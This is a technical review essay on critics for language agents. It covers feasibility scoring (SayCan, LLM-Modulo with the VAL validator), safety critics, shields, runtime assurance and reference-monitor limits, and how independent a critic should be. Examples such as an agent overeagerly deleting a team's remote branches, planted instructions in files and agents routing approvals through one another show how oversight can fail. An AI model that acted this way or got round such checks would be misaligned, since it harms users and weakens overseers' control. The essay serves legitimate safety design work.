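# Separate feasibility and safety critics for language agents

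## Why separate proposing an action from judging it?

In a language agent, a language model chooses actions and the software around it carries them out. The actions may be tool calls, such as running a command or changing a booking, or the skills of a robot. The component that suggests an action is the proposer. Some agents also have a critic, which judges each action before it takes effect. Critics come from several fields. Roboticists estimate whether a robot can do what a language model suggests, planning researchers write programs that check a plan step by step, and specialists in formal methods (the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems) compute filters that remove unsafe actions. Developers also use one language model to review another's actions.

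Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes a loop without a critic, using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, sends the model the user's request and the history so far. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. The harness runs any tool call, adds the output to the history and queries the model again, until the model returns a message. A critic adds a step before execution, so the loop becomes observe, propose, judge, execute. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), a framework for comparing agent designs, divides judging into evaluating the candidate actions and selecting one, and notes that many early agents did neither.

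*How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an everyday example adapted from Anthropic's incident log. A user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in a code repository. Local branches are stored on the user's own machine, and remote ones are on a server that the whole team may share. The agent lists the remote branches (observe). The model then writes a pattern to match names that look old and a command to delete every match (propose). Without a critic, the harness runs the command, which may delete a colleague's unfinished work. A critic would first check the command against the request, and refuse it because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

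The check has to come before execution because, as *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points out, people can correct a chatbot's wrong answer before anyone acts on it, while an agent's wrong action has already happened. Not every action needs a check, though. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a design that checks selected proposals, including "write calls", which change something in the environment, such as deleting the branches rather than just listing them.

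### Feasible and safe

A feasibility critic judges whether an action can succeed in the current state, and a safety critic judges whether it would break a rule or lead to harm. An action can pass either check, both or neither, as four versions of the branch task show.

| Proposed action | Feasible | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a local branch that the user named and whose changes are already in the main version | yes | yes |
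| Delete every remote branch that matches a pattern, from an account with permission to do so | yes | no |
| Delete a local branch that the user named but that no longer exists | no | yes |
| Delete the team's main branch on a server that rejects such deletions | no | no |

The pattern deletion is the case that a feasibility critic will approve, however accurate it is. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build their experiments around tool calls that would run but that a stated policy forbids, to avoid confusing an agent's permission with its ability.

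Attempting a safe but infeasible action usually only wastes time. Robots often face this problem. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a language model that suggests using a vacuum cleaner on a spilled drink when there isn't one in the room. The attempt on the main branch also does no damage, but only while the server keeps its present settings, so a safety critic should still refuse it.

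The two judgments also need different evidence. Feasibility is a matter of fact, so a developer can let a robot try a skill many times and record how often it works. Safety depends on both the facts and a rule that somebody has to supply. Learning that rule by trial is a poor option when the failed trials are the events the critic is meant to prevent.

### What a critic can return

The mildest output a critic can give is a score, which the system weighs against the proposer's own preference. SayCan, the robot system of Ahn and colleagues, works this way. In such a system, a strong enough preference can outweigh a poor score, whereas a veto blocks the action however confident the proposer is.

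A critic can also replace the action with another. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fell unconscious in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with this incident and then describes the general scheme. The proposer, here the pilot, supplies a desired input *u*<sub>des</sub>. The critic takes *u*<sub>des</sub> and the current state *x* and returns the actual input *u*<sub>act</sub>. It must keep the system within its safety constraints and, subject to that, keep *u*<sub>act</sub> as close to *u*<sub>des</sub> as possible, so it usually passes the pilot's input through unchanged.

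*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to agents that learn by trial and error. These shields either replace an unsafe action with a safe one or give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Replacement is harder to apply to a coding agent because shell commands have no measure of distance as natural as the numerical distance between two control signals. It is unclear, for example, which harmless command is closest to a mass deletion.

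The remaining option is for the critic to advise the agent. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe a loop in which a language model generates plans and a bank of critics tests them. A critic can respond with only "no, try again", name one fault, list all the faults, or suggest a different plan. Advice can come close to replacing the agent's action. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), a critic inspects an application's live state without changing anything and returns a written critique with a corrected next step. A supervisor in the same work tells the agent that its next action "has been decided for you". But both messages reach the agent as text, so they take effect only if the model follows them.

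Designs often combine a veto with advice. The critic in *Think Before You Act* discards a proposal that fails the check, and the model then proposes again using temporary feedback, up to a fixed number of revisions.

### Four kinds of independence

Software engineers long ago had to decide how independent a reviewer should be. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) distinguishes three kinds of independence. Technically independent reviewers form their own understanding of the problem with their own people and tools, managerially independent reviewers decide what to examine and when, and financially independent reviewers have a budget that the developers' managers do not control. The assessment also describes an "embedded" reviewer who works alongside the developers, shares their checklists and reports to the same management.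 Strictly, this reviewer has none of the three kinds of independence, and any that remains depends on personal diligence.

For critics of language agents the useful divisions are a little different: model weights, information, training signal, and the authority to stop execution.

A critic may catch the proposer's mistakes if it has different weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output. This helps only to the extent that the two models fail on different cases, and they may share many mistakes because developers train their models on much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures this overlap by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a measure of overlapping mistakes that adjusts for agreement by chance.

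A separate critic can have less information than the proposer, or more. In Claude Code, Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the critic so that a persuasive excuse cannot sway the verdict. The critic in *From Uncertainty to Action* can get more information than the proposer by using tools to look things up.

A model's training signal is whatever its training rewarded. In SayCan, the language model learned from text, while the component that judges feasibility learned from a reward of 1 when a skill succeeded and 0 when it failed. Two models with different weights can still share a training signal. If human approval shaped both, for instance, whatever fools the human raters may get past both models.

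A critic has authority over the proposer if the harness waits for its decision and will not run an action it refuses, whatever the proposer outputs next. Instructing the agent to ask before doing anything dangerous, which is many developers' first idea, does not provide this authority, because the model being checked still decides when to ask. The critic can also lose its authority later. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* repeats a warning that the arrangement breaks down once agents can route approvals through one another.

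The simplest critic is the same model with a second prompt that asks whether the action is safe. It has the same weights and training signal as the proposer, and it usually sees the same conversation. It can be separate only in authority, and only if the harness enforces its answer. The embedded reviewer is in the same position. Chen and colleagues also question whether a model's verdict on an action affects which action that model chooses.

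### The case for a separate critic

A critic can be much simpler than the proposer. An agent that tidies up branches well has to read the history, work out which lines of work have ended and guess what the user would miss. A critic that enforces the rule "delete only branches that the user named" only has to compare two lists. Hobbs and colleagues make the same argument about aircraft and other machines. Verifiers of the safety mechanism can ignore the performance goals, so their work does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex. For learned controllers that nobody can yet verify completely, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore turns to a run-time monitor with a verified safe controller as a fallback.

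This argument loses some of its force when the critic is itself a language model. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, but Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that language models benefit from this. They argue that if a model answers by approximate recall, the difficulty of the problem is irrelevant, so the model may check answers as badly as it finds them. They wrote about 2024 models, which were far weaker than today's. Their point about guarantees has held up better. An exact checker can give guarantees relative to its model of the task, whereas a language model's reliability has to be measured.

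Separation also makes maintenance easier. A developer can install a new proposer and keep the old critic, and in Hobbs and colleagues' scheme, the developer doesn't have to repeat the safety verification. The developer can also test the critic alone, safely, by running it on recorded actions with known labels. This test is less informative about a new proposer whose actions differ from the recorded ones. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that the mechanism is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

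A separate critic can also have a different goal from the model that proposes actions. The mass deletion did serve the task as the model understood it. Anthropic calls this overeager behavior and finds it tricky to catch, because it looks like reasonable problem-solving that has gone past what the user authorized. A critic can be given the single task of deciding whether the user authorized the deletion, with no credit for a tidy repository. It can then refuse the deletion whether the proposal came from overeagerness, an honest mistake, instructions that an attacker planted in a file, or a model pursuing its own goals. Companies separate duties for a similar reason when they bar the employee who requests a payment from approving it.

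### The case for a single model

The alternative is to train one model to act well and let it act. Engineers of self-driving cars have argued over this choice for years. In a modular car, one component recognizes objects and passes its results to others that predict movement and plan a path. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), this design loses information because components filter what they pass on, and separately trained components have objectives that do not fit together. Errors also spread from one component to the next. In an example from *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. But a single learned system is hard to interpret, according to the same paper.

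A version of the argument exists for coding agents. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, compares passing work between agents to the telephone game. In this view, actions carry implicit decisions, and an agent that does not know about them makes conflicting ones. The proposed remedy is to give every agent the full history.

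Critics also make mistakes when they lack context. If the user said an hour ago that every branch starting with "test" could be deleted, a critic that receives only the latest message will block a deletion the user wanted. Anthropic accepts a similar loss. Its critic does not receive tool outputs, so it cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job's identifier or made it up. Withholding information makes a critic independent, but on Cognition's view it is a defect. Every check also takes time, and the Air Force told the National Research Council that the further its reviewers were from the developers, the later their findings arrived.

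These objections seem to apply more to dividing up the work than to adding a critic. A critic that only reads and answers cannot make a conflicting edit. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) reports that Cognition itself has moved toward keeping the writing in a single thread and having separate agents review the code. A critic cannot supply the good judgment that leads an agent to ask which branches the user meant before it writes any command. That has to come from training the proposer, and a developer who trains the proposer well can still keep the critic.

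### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

A critic can err by letting a dangerous action through or by blocking a harmless one. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous and 980 are harmless. The critic blocks 17 of the dangerous actions and lets 3 through, so its miss rate is 3/20, or 15%. It also blocks 49 of the harmless ones, so its false-alarm rate is 49/980, or 5%. Because harmless actions are far more common than dangerous ones, 49 of the critic's 66 refusals, about three in four, are mistaken. Over a long task with 100 harmless actions, this critic will block five of them on average, and if its errors are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%.

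A critic can bring its miss rate to zero by refusing every action, or its false-alarm rate to zero by accepting every action. Between these extremes, a developer can usually set a threshold, and a stricter one reduces misses but increases false alarms. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) proposes fixing a minimum level of safety first, then choosing the threshold that meets it and accepts the largest number of correct actions.

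When the critic is a language model, the rates can vary from one test to the next because the model may judge the same action differently each time. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* therefore recommends that evaluators repeat their tests and report the variation. Neither rate reflects how bad a miss is, since losing a scratch branch and losing a customer database each count as one miss.

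## How do feasibility critics limit what a language model may plan?

A feasibility critic can estimate how likely each step is to work just before an agent takes it, or it can check a whole plan against exact rules before the first step. The first approach, called affordance scoring, began for language models with SayCan, a robot system that Ahn and colleagues built in 2022. It works for physical skills that nobody can describe in exact rules, but its scores are only estimates. Kambhampati and colleagues take the second approach in LLM-Modulo, a loop in which a language model proposes plans and critics check them. This method can give guarantees, but only where somebody has written the rules down.

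### How SayCan chooses a step

SayCan runs on a mobile robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper. Its developers supply a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge", "pick up the sponge" and "go to the table". Each skill has a short description, a policy (the program that moves the robot) and an affordance score, the estimated probability that the skill will succeed if the robot tries it from its current state. When a person makes a request, such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?", the system runs a loop:

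1. The language model receives the request and the steps chosen so far. For every skill on the list, it gives the probability that the skill's description comes next in the plan.
2. The affordance functions score every skill from the robot's current state.
3. The system multiplies the two numbers for each skill.
4. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product.
5. The system adds that skill's description to the plan and returns to step 1. It stops when "done" has the highest product.

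A language model can both generate text and calculate how probable a given text is. SayCan's basic version uses only the second ability, so the model never writes a plan in its own words.

Suppose the robot is in an empty part of the kitchen when the request about the spilled drink arrives. The language model gives 0.5 to "pick up the sponge" and 0.3 to "find a sponge". No sponge is within reach, so the affordance scores are 0.05 for picking one up and 0.9 for finding one. The products are 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. Once it is in front of the sponge, the affordance score for picking it up rises, and the robot chooses that skill next.

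Write *i* for the instruction, *s* for the current state and *ℓ* for the description of a skill. The score is then

p(progress | *i*, *s*, *ℓ*) ∝ p(success | *s*, *ℓ*) × p(*ℓ* | *i*)

The left side is the probability that this skill brings the robot closer to completing the instruction. The right side contains the affordance score and the language model's probability. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Proportionality is enough to find the skill with the highest value.

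The formula depends on two assumptions by Ahn and colleagues. They assume that a failed skill makes no progress, and they treat the language model's probability for a skill's description as the chance that the skill, if it succeeds, is the right one.

The first assumption is reasonable in a kitchen, although a failed grasp may sometimes push a can to an easier position. But the formula counts every failure as no progress, whether the gripper misses a glass or knocks it to the floor, so SayCan's score measures feasibility, not safety. The second assumption holds less well, because a language model's probability for a phrase depends on its wording as well as its usefulness. Ahn and colleagues found that misspelling a skill name, or writing "a" instead of "an", could cause problems.

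### When a value function is a success probability

SayCan takes its affordance scores from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its attempts. A value function estimates the total reward a policy will earn from a given state onwards. In a video game, that total might combine points, time and lives, and it would not be a probability.

SayCan's only rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a policy that succeeds with probability *p* has an expected total reward of 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*. The value therefore equals the probability of success, but only without discounting, the common practice of giving later rewards less weight. With a discount of 1% per time step, a certain success 20 steps away would have a value of about 0.82. Human raters judged success from videos of the robot's attempts, and an attempt counted as successful if two out of three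 agreed that it was.

The robot in the experiments was further from this ideal than one would expect from the formula. According to an appendix to the SayCan paper, only the "pick up" skills used a learned value function in the main tests. Its output had to be rescaled so that 0.2 or less counted as 0 and 0.5 or more counted as 1. The score for going somewhere depended on the distance. Putting an object down always scored 1.0, because the language model could usually tell that this comes after picking something up. "Done" had a fixed score of 0.1, so that the robot would stop when nothing useful was feasible.

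Even for picking up objects, SayCan took its score from the value function of a policy trained in simulation. It moved the arm with a different policy, which imitated human demonstrations and succeeded more often. A score of 0.8 therefore helps rank skills, but it is not a measured 80% chance of success.

### Results in the kitchen

Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions in a mock kitchen and a real office kitchen, with 15 kinds of object and five known locations. The language model was Google's PaLM. Raters judged separately whether the robot chose a correct plan and whether it carried out the plan. The two planning columns below are for the mock kitchen.

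| Type of instruction | Number | Correct plan, language model's score only | Correct plan, both scores | Carried out, mock kitchen | Carried out, real kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single skill | 15 | 73% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Abstract nouns ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 53% | 67% | 47% | 40% |
| Abstract verbs ("restock the rice chips") | 15 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 73% |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 93% | 93% | 87% | 47% |
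| Dependent on the current state | 11 | 18% | 64% | 55% | 55% |
| Requests from crowd workers and kitchen users | 15 | 67% | 87% | 87% | 60% |
| Many steps | 15 | 67% | 73% | 47% | 47% |
| All | 101 | 67% | 84% | 74% | 60% |

The affordance scores raised the number of correct plans from 68 to 85. Five of those 17 extra plans came from the 11 instructions that depend on the current state. For example, a request to put a can on the far counter needs different steps when the robot is already holding the can, and the language model cannot determine this from the request alone. When the instruction spelled out the steps, the affordance scores made no difference, and on the longest tasks they added one correct plan. The groups are small, so only the larger differences are informative.

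SayCan's advantage is 10 percentage points, not 17, when it is compared with another version without affordance scores. In this version, the language model wrote each step freely and the system matched it to the most similar skill description. That version planned 74% of the instructions correctly.

A feasibility critic can remove steps that won't work, but it can't add a useful step that the language model didn't propose. In SayCan, the language model caused 65% of planning errors and the affordance scores caused 35%. On long tasks the language model often stopped too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. Most failures on the state-dependent instructions came from wrong affordance scores. When Ahn and colleagues replaced PaLM with FLAN, a weaker language model, correct plans fell from 84% to 70% and successful executions from 74% to 61%.

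A correct plan can still fail when the robot attempts it. In the real kitchen, 81% of plans were correct, but only 60% of executions succeeded. The gap was widest for drawers, which Ahn and colleagues added in a separate test. The robot chose the correct plan in all 21 trials but carried it out in only 33% of them. The affordance score for these skills was a simple rule that treated every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot was next to the drawer. The rule could not predict the robot's frequent failures to open the drawer far enough or close it completely.

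SayCan also has trouble recovering from such a failure. After attempting a skill, it adds the skill's description to the plan whether or not the attempt worked, so the language model continues as if the drawer were open. The next affordance scores may reveal the problem, but only if they depend on what went wrong.

### The fixed list restricts the plan first

Much of the restriction in SayCan comes from its list of skills, which applies before the system calculates any score. The robot will never choose to vacuum up a spill or call a cleaner, because neither is on the list. The version without affordance scores kept the list and still planned two-thirds of the instructions correctly.

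The developers also judged feasibility in advance when they chose the skills for the list. They worked on 551 skills but used only those that performed well and suited longer tasks. For instance, they left drawers out of the main test because the robot opened them too inconsistently. A skill that isn't on the list cannot run, so the list acts as a veto, unlike the affordance scores.

This protection reduces flexibility because each new skill needs a policy, a description and an affordance function, and usually an example in the language model's prompt. Broad entries on the list also weaken the protection. A coding agent's tools form a similar list, but a single tool such as "run a shell command" lets the agent both list the branches in a repository and delete them.

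### LLM-Modulo checks the whole plan

LLM-Modulo comes from research on automated planning, where a task has an exact description. Researchers usually write this description in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The description lists the objects, the starting state, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes.

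The standard exercise is to rearrange stacks of blocks. The four actions are picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking a block (*Search, Fail, Recover*, 2026). The hand can hold only one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. A program called VAL checks a plan by simulating it. VAL checks that the first action's preconditions hold in the starting state, applies the action's effects, does the same for each later action, and then compares the result with the goal.

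Suppose a red block is on top of a blue one, and the goal is to have the blue block on the red one. A language model proposes to pick up the blue block and stack it on the red one. VAL rejects the first action because the red block is still on top of the blue one. The model then proposes to unstack the red block, put it on the table, pick up the blue block, and stack it on the red one. Each action's preconditions hold when it is taken, and the final state matches the goal, so VAL accepts the plan.

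LLM-Modulo can use several critics like VAL at once. Another component, often a language model itself, translates the plan into the format each critic needs. When the critics find faults, a controller combines their comments into a new prompt for the language model. The loop ends when the critics accept a plan or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish hard critics, which judge whether a plan is correct, from soft critics, which judge style and preference. A hard critic might check that the preconditions hold, the timing is consistent or the resources are sufficient, while a soft critic might judge whether a robot's behavior would seem strange to the people around it. A language model can act as a soft critic, but Kambhampati and colleagues don't accept one as a hard critic where they want a guarantee. The system can return a plan once all the hard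 critics approve it, even if a soft critic still objects.

A sound critic never accepts a plan that violates its specification, the exact statement of what the plan must satisfy. If all the hard critics are sound, every plan the loop outputs meets their specifications, however unreliable the language model is. The language model determines whether the loop finds a plan.

The specification can still be wrong. If the description of the blocks omits that one is too heavy to lift, VAL will accept a plan that the robot can't carry out. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model could help draft the description and human experts could correct it. SayCan's value function learned the conditions for a good grasp from attempts, so its developers did not have to write them down. But SayCan chooses one step at a time and never checks that the remaining steps can reach the goal.

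*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) explains why the final approval should come from outside the language model. If a person keeps asking for corrections until the answer looks right, the success may be due to that person's knowledge. Kambhampati compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious cues. An automatic checker gives no hints beyond the faults it reports, and it can approve a plan that no one present could have checked.

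### How often the loop finds a plan

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested the loop with GPT-4 as the proposer and VAL as the critic. GPT-4 alone had solved about 34% of the full set of block-stacking problems. On 50 problems it had failed at first, it found valid plans for 41 (82%) within 15 rounds of feedback, and it needed 3.68 rounds on average when it succeeded. Kambhampati and colleagues summarize this as an improvement "to 82%", which understates the result because it leaves out the problems GPT-4 solved alone. If the 50 were typical of its failures, the loop would solve about 88% of all the problems.

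In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a language model solved 88% of 100 block-stacking problems when the plan validator VAL was the critic. It solved only 55% when a language model was the critic, largely because that critic accepted many invalid plans.

The loop worked less well when the proposer produced few good plans. On delivery problems with trucks and airplanes, GPT-4 solved 35 of the 50 that it had first failed. It solved only 5 of 50 block problems with misleading names, such as "attack" for "pick up". VAL's checks don't depend on names, so they were just as accurate on these problems, but GPT-4 rarely proposed a plan that VAL could accept.

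Travel planning is closer to what people ask of language agents. A typical request is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach on a budget of $1,400, and the plan must name flights, meals, attractions and a place to stay for each day. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo on 180 such requests. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam et al., 2024) later tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly et al., 2024) tested o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers. All three studies allowed at most ten rounds.

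| Proposer | Valid travel plans without critics | Valid travel plans with critics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 25% |
| o1-preview | 10% | 65% |

The critics came from the benchmark's own tests, so any plan that satisfied all of them was certain to count as valid. The experiments measure how often the proposer could find an acceptable plan within ten rounds. The best proposer benefited the most. This was also true on 110 hard block-stacking problems that needed at least 20 steps, where o1-preview's success rate rose from about 24% to 98% within seven rounds. The smaller o1-mini rose from about 1% to 10% in four rounds.

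Each kind of travel critic helped. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1.1% of plans were valid when critics checked only the format, 1.6% when they checked only hard constraints such as the budget, and 2.8% when they checked only common-sense constraints. With all the critics together, 5% were valid. These are differences of a few plans out of 180, but they are consistent with the expectation that a proposer will keep making mistakes that no critic reports.

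In a calendar task with GPT-4o-mini, explaining a refusal consistently worked better than refusing without a reason, but naming one fault worked about as well as listing them all. Changing the proposer's options sometimes had a larger effect than adding detail to the feedback. When the travel system removed rejected accommodation from the next prompt, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21% to 36%. This resembles SayCan's fixed list, except that the critic shortens the list during the task.

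The calendar task also shows how an exact critic can raise false alarms. Some problems had several valid meeting times, but the benchmark's original test accepted only one, so Gundawar and colleagues had to rewrite it to accept them all. The original test would have rejected valid times, even though it would never have approved an invalid one. Soundness guarantees that a critic approves no plan that violates its specification, but it doesn't limit how many valid plans the critic rejects.

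Repeated proposals raised the cost of the travel experiment with o1-preview from $68 without critics to about $432 with them, but the loop produced so many more valid plans that each one cost just under $4 in both cases. A critic can also make a cheaper model competitive. On the calendar task, GPT-4o-mini with a critic and up to 50 rounds reached 97% for $2.48, while o1-mini without a critic reached 94% for $2.70.

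A loop of this kind has no good way to recognize an impossible task. Valmeekam and colleagues changed 100 block-stacking problems so that no plan could reach the goal. The o1-preview model identified 27 of them as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. VAL would reject all 54, but rejecting individual plans does not prove that no valid plan exists. The system would use up its rounds and stop, just as it does when a plan exists but the model can't find it.

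### Later scoring systems

SayCan's successors still combined a language model's preferences with other scores, but they changed where the scores apply. *Grounded Decoding* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) removed the fixed list of skills. Instead, the model writes a command one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the system multiplies the model's probability for a token by a score for how well the command so far, including that token, fits the robot's surroundings. The robot then carries out the finished command.

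The scoring function therefore has to judge incomplete commands. After "pick up", it should give a high score if the robot can pick up at least one object. Once the next token names an object, the score should fall unless the robot can pick up that object. The robot also needs a policy that can follow freely worded commands, so the policy, rather than the list, now limits what the robot can do.

Huang and colleagues also multiply in scores for safety and individual users' preferences. They suggest hand-written rules for strict safety constraints. A learned safety score has the same kind of influence as a feasibility score and does not rule out an option unless a rule sets the score to zero.

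SayCan evaluates only the next step, which can lead to feasible but wasteful plans. *SayCanPay* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt, 2023) adds a third score for how much an action is likely to help in the long run. In one example, a simulated agent can pick up a red key or a green ball. The two actions are equally feasible, but picking up the ball leads to the goal sooner, so it gets a higher third score.

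Their system can also compare several plans at once. It keeps a small number of partial plans, extends each with several possible actions, and retains the extensions with the best combined scores. When all the plans are complete, it chooses the one with the highest score after adjusting for length. It plans before the agent acts, so unlike SayCan it can't observe the room again between steps, and the models have to keep track of how each action would change the room.

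The feasibility score in SayCanPay is also less direct than SayCan's. Hazra and colleagues train it on successful plans from an expert planning program. The expert's action at a given point is the positive example, and the negative examples include its actions at other points in the same plan. Some of those actions might also have been feasible at the given point. The score can therefore favor what an expert would do next, which helps with planning but differs from the probability that an action will succeed.

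### One network or a separate critic

A single network that learned both what to do and what is possible might not need a separate feasibility score. In 2022, Ahn and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by giving each full instruction directly to a policy trained to imitate human demonstrations, without a language model to divide it into steps. The robot completed none of the 101 instructions. However, the policy had learned to follow short commands, so the result is weak evidence about larger networks trained on whole tasks.

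Huang and colleagues considered a more capable alternative, models that learn from both images and text. They argued in 2023 that such models could not serve as general feasibility critics because they did not account for the robot's body. For example, a cup may be visible but out of the robot's reach. They made an exception for models that developers train further on data from that robot.

Many developers have since taken that route with vision-language-action models, in which a network receives camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. In π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, the same network names the next subtask in words and then produces the movements for it. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from the same year, uses one model to reason about the task and plan the steps, and another to move the robot. The planning model can also judge progress,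 but the system has no separate feasibility critic like SayCan's, which gave each skill in a list a success score.

Combining the two judgments in a single network removes the need for a list of skills and a hand-tuned score for each one. But developers then have much more difficulty telling whether a bad choice came from an error in interpreting the request or in estimating what the robot could do. Ahn and colleagues kept the judgments separate, so they could divide their planning errors between the language model and the affordance scores.

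Language models can also now do much of the planning that researchers once expected only from specialized programs. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models cannot plan by themselves, but newer models have made that claim outdated. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave several models 360 new planning tasks, including block-stacking problems with up to 477 blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools, while the best conventional planner solved 234 within its limits of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the meaningful names, the kind of change that had caused earlier models to fail.

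Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through the validator VAL and discarded the ones that failed. Gemini produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks. A stronger model proposes fewer invalid plans, but the user still needs the validator to identify them.

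## What do shields and runtime monitors guarantee?

The plan validator VAL checks a whole plan before the agent takes the first step, while runtime monitors and shields check the agent as it acts. A runtime monitor stops or reports violations of the specification. Developers compute a shield from the specification and a simplified model of the environment, called an abstraction. Monitors and shields can come with a mathematical proof, but every such proof holds only under certain conditions. The oldest of these conditions come from computer security.

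### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) assumed that a legitimate user might run a hostile program. It recommended a reference monitor. Every time a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do.

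The mechanism must meet three conditions. It must be tamper-proof, since a hostile program could otherwise rewrite the check. The system must always invoke it, because any program that skips the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must then meet the other two conditions itself. Finally, it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Otherwise, nobody can know whether it works in every case.

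Anderson applied these conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, for example to handle input and output. The check was therefore not always invoked. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely. Testers had also broken into it repeatedly. Even if they had failed, Anderson argues, this would not have shown that the system was secure, because attacks they had not tried might have succeeded.

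The conditions have barely changed since. The US standards body NIST lists the same three in its catalog of security controls, which CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces. None of NIST's standard baselines requires them, not even the one for high-impact systems. NIST's *general reference monitor concept* extends the idea from file access to "any mechanism that enforces a constraint", which would include a critic for a language agent. The second condition is hard to meet for an agent that can write and run scripts, because the monitor has to check what a script does as well as the command that starts it. A critic that is itself a large language model fails the third condition, since nobody can yet analyze one completely.

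### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Even a monitor that meets all three conditions may be unable to enforce a given policy. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out the limits for monitors that watch one execution step by step and stop it when it is about to break the policy. Such a monitor does not analyze the program's code, so it has no information about what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

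One of his examples is the policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor is an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. It starts in the state "no file read", which allows every step. Reading a file moves it to the state "file read", which allows every step except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the automaton has no rule for that step, and the monitor stops the program.

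Schneider derives the limits from three facts about such monitors:

1. The monitor judges each execution by itself, without comparing it with others.
2. If a partial execution breaks the policy, the monitor can't let it continue in the hope that later steps will repair it, because the program might end at that point.
3. The monitor must reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps.

Together these mean that the policy must be a safety property, which requires that some "bad thing" never happens. In symbols, write *σ* for an execution and *Γ* for the set of executions that the policy allows. The policy is a safety property if

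*σ* ∉ *Γ* ⇒ there is a step *i* such that no continuation of the first *i* steps of *σ* is in *Γ*

A monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if every violation has a definite moment after which nothing can repair it.

A monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce eventual completion. For example, suppose a rule says that a customer who has paid must eventually receive the service. However long the seller delays, the service could still be delivered later, so the monitor can never establish that the rule has been broken. Stopping the seller's program would also ensure that the service never arrives. The monitor can enforce a weaker rule, that after a payment the program may take no action except delivering the service, but the program can comply with that rule by taking no action.

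A deadline turns eventual completion into a safety property, but a monitor can't always enforce it. A monitor can limit a user's wait for a resource to 1,000 program steps, because it can stop the program before step 1,001. It can't enforce a 60-second limit in the same way, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

Monitors also cannot enforce information-flow policies exactly, but for a different reason. Suppose nobody should be able to infer a secret number from a program's output. In one execution, the secret is 7 and the output is 3. Whether this reveals anything depends on what the output would have been for other secrets, but the monitor observes only this execution. Developers therefore enforce a stricter safety property, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file. This stops leaks through messages, but it also blocks every harmless message sent after a file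 read.

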